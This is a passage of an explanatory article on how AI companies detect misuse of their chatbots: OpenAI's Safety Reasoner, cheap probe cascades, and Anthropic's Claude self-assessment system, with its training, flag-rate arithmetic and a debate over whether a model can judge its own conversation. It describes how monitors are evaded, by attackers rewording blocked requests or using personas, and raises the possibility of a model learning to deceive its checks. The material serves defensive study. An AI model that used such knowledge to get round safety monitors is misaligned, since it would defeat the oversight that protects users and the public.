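These classifiers detect topics, which are usually easier to recognise than harm. A question about how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics is plainly about biology, even if a later question in the same conversation is hard to judge. Screening by topic therefore makes high recall easier to reach, but Safety Reasoner has to review many harmless messages from students and doctors.

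OpenAI also runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously in some cases, so the user doesn't wait for its result. If it detects unsafe content, OpenAI can still step in, but the user may already have seen that content. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner instead checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time.

Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing in some launches, according to OpenAI's October 2025 announcement. That equals about 19% of the computing used for everything else. OpenAI often spends relatively more computing on safety when a model is new. The announcement doesn't include the share of traffic that Safety Reasoner reviewed, so the 16% figure isn't enough to calculate how much computing a single check uses.

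### Reusing work the chatbot has already done

A separate guard has to process the whole conversation after the chatbot has already done so. A probe avoids this repetition by using the chatbot's internal state as its input. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use cascades that start with probes, which cost orders of magnitude less to run than language-model classifiers.

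Anthropic has also found a way to get a fuller judgement from the same stored work. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system that has run since June 2026:

1. Claude replies to the user as usual.
2. The system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude returns a compact assessment. It covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, a priority score for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

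The user never sees the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation, according to a Chinese news report on the system, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

The keys and values for the conversation are still in memory, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write the assessment. If the instruction and assessment came to 100 tokens after a 10,000-token conversation, Claude would process 1% as many tokens as a separate guard that read everything again. 凤凰网 reports that this adds less than 2% to computation in production, compared with almost a quarter for some separate classifiers. It also reports an output of about ten tokens, which is too short for a full sentence, so that figure probably leaves out the explanation.

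At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so a harmful conversation that both missed wouldn't count as an error, and one that only self-assessment caught would count as a false positive.

A 1% false-positive rate is also too high to justify acting on a single flag. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags in a day to its safety team.

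Grouping flags by account helps separate misuse from false alarms. For example, if the team reviews any account with at least three flags in a day, an innocent user with 20 conversations would reach that threshold only 0.1% of the time, assuming false alarms are independent. A user who misused Claude in five of the 20 would reach it about 93% of the time. But real false alarms cluster, since a crime novelist or a security researcher might trigger them all day. 凤凰网 describes a partial remedy for researchers, in which an administrator adds to the assessment instruction a list of the systems the researchers have permission to test.

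凤凰网 credits self-assessment with detecting several cases, including more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, and a group that used Claude Code to automate romance scams.

The training resembles that of a reasoning guard, although Claude writes very little. In 凤凰网's account, Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the format, the verdict, the category and subcategory of harm, the record of whether Claude refused, and how close the priority score was to the stronger model's. None of these six rewards covers the explanation, so training did not directly reward Claude for making it faithful.

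Anthropic also left cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training examples to test whether Claude could still recognise them. Recall barely fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. Claude wrote only a brief judgement each time, although supporters of reasoning guards expect written reasoning to help with unfamiliar harms. Claude's size and general knowledge may explain the result, since few dedicated guards are nearly as capable.

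### Can a model judge its own conversation?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the judge isn't independent of the model it judges. A small moderation model may understand less, but it hasn't been influenced by the disguise or invented persona that got the chatbot to cooperate. Self-assessment returns the conversation to the model that was deceived and assumes that asking it to reflect will undo the deception. It also leaves a business customer with no check independent of Anthropic's model.

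One result reported by 凤凰网 gives the objection some support. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a way to block attacks in real time, it cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. However, 凤凰网 attributes this to feedback, because a blocked attacker learns what triggered the block and can keep rewording the request. Anthropic's offline use of the system hides that information from attackers but lets the first harmful replies through.

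The main reply is that recognising misuse takes intelligence, so a small independent guard may miss too much to be a useful safeguard. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* argues that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so more powerful models could catch subtle problems. Zhang and colleagues report that models assess themselves better as they become more capable. In a test of four model sizes described by 凤凰网, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

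A separate classifier may also be only partly independent of the model it checks. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's other classifiers are prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models. They read a conversation without having taken part in it, but they may share some of Claude's blind spots. Self-assessment can inherit more blind spots from the stronger model that wrote its training examples, as 凤凰网 notes.

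In practice, both sides want self-assessment used alongside other safeguards. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an additional layer of defence and use its findings to improve their other classifiers. O'Shei expects companies to combine it with fixed controls that a model can't bypass through persuasion.

Researchers could measure how much the lack of independence weakens detection. They would collect conversations in which an attack had succeeded, then compare Claude's self-assessments with those of a fresh copy of the same model given each conversation as a document to review. If the fresh copy caught many more attacks, the attacker's framing would be carrying over into the self-assessment. If both did equally well, O'Shei's objection would be much weaker for this kind of attack. A fresh copy wouldn't help against a model that had learned to deceive, because it would have learned to deceive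 too. Catching the deception would take a separately trained classifier or a person.
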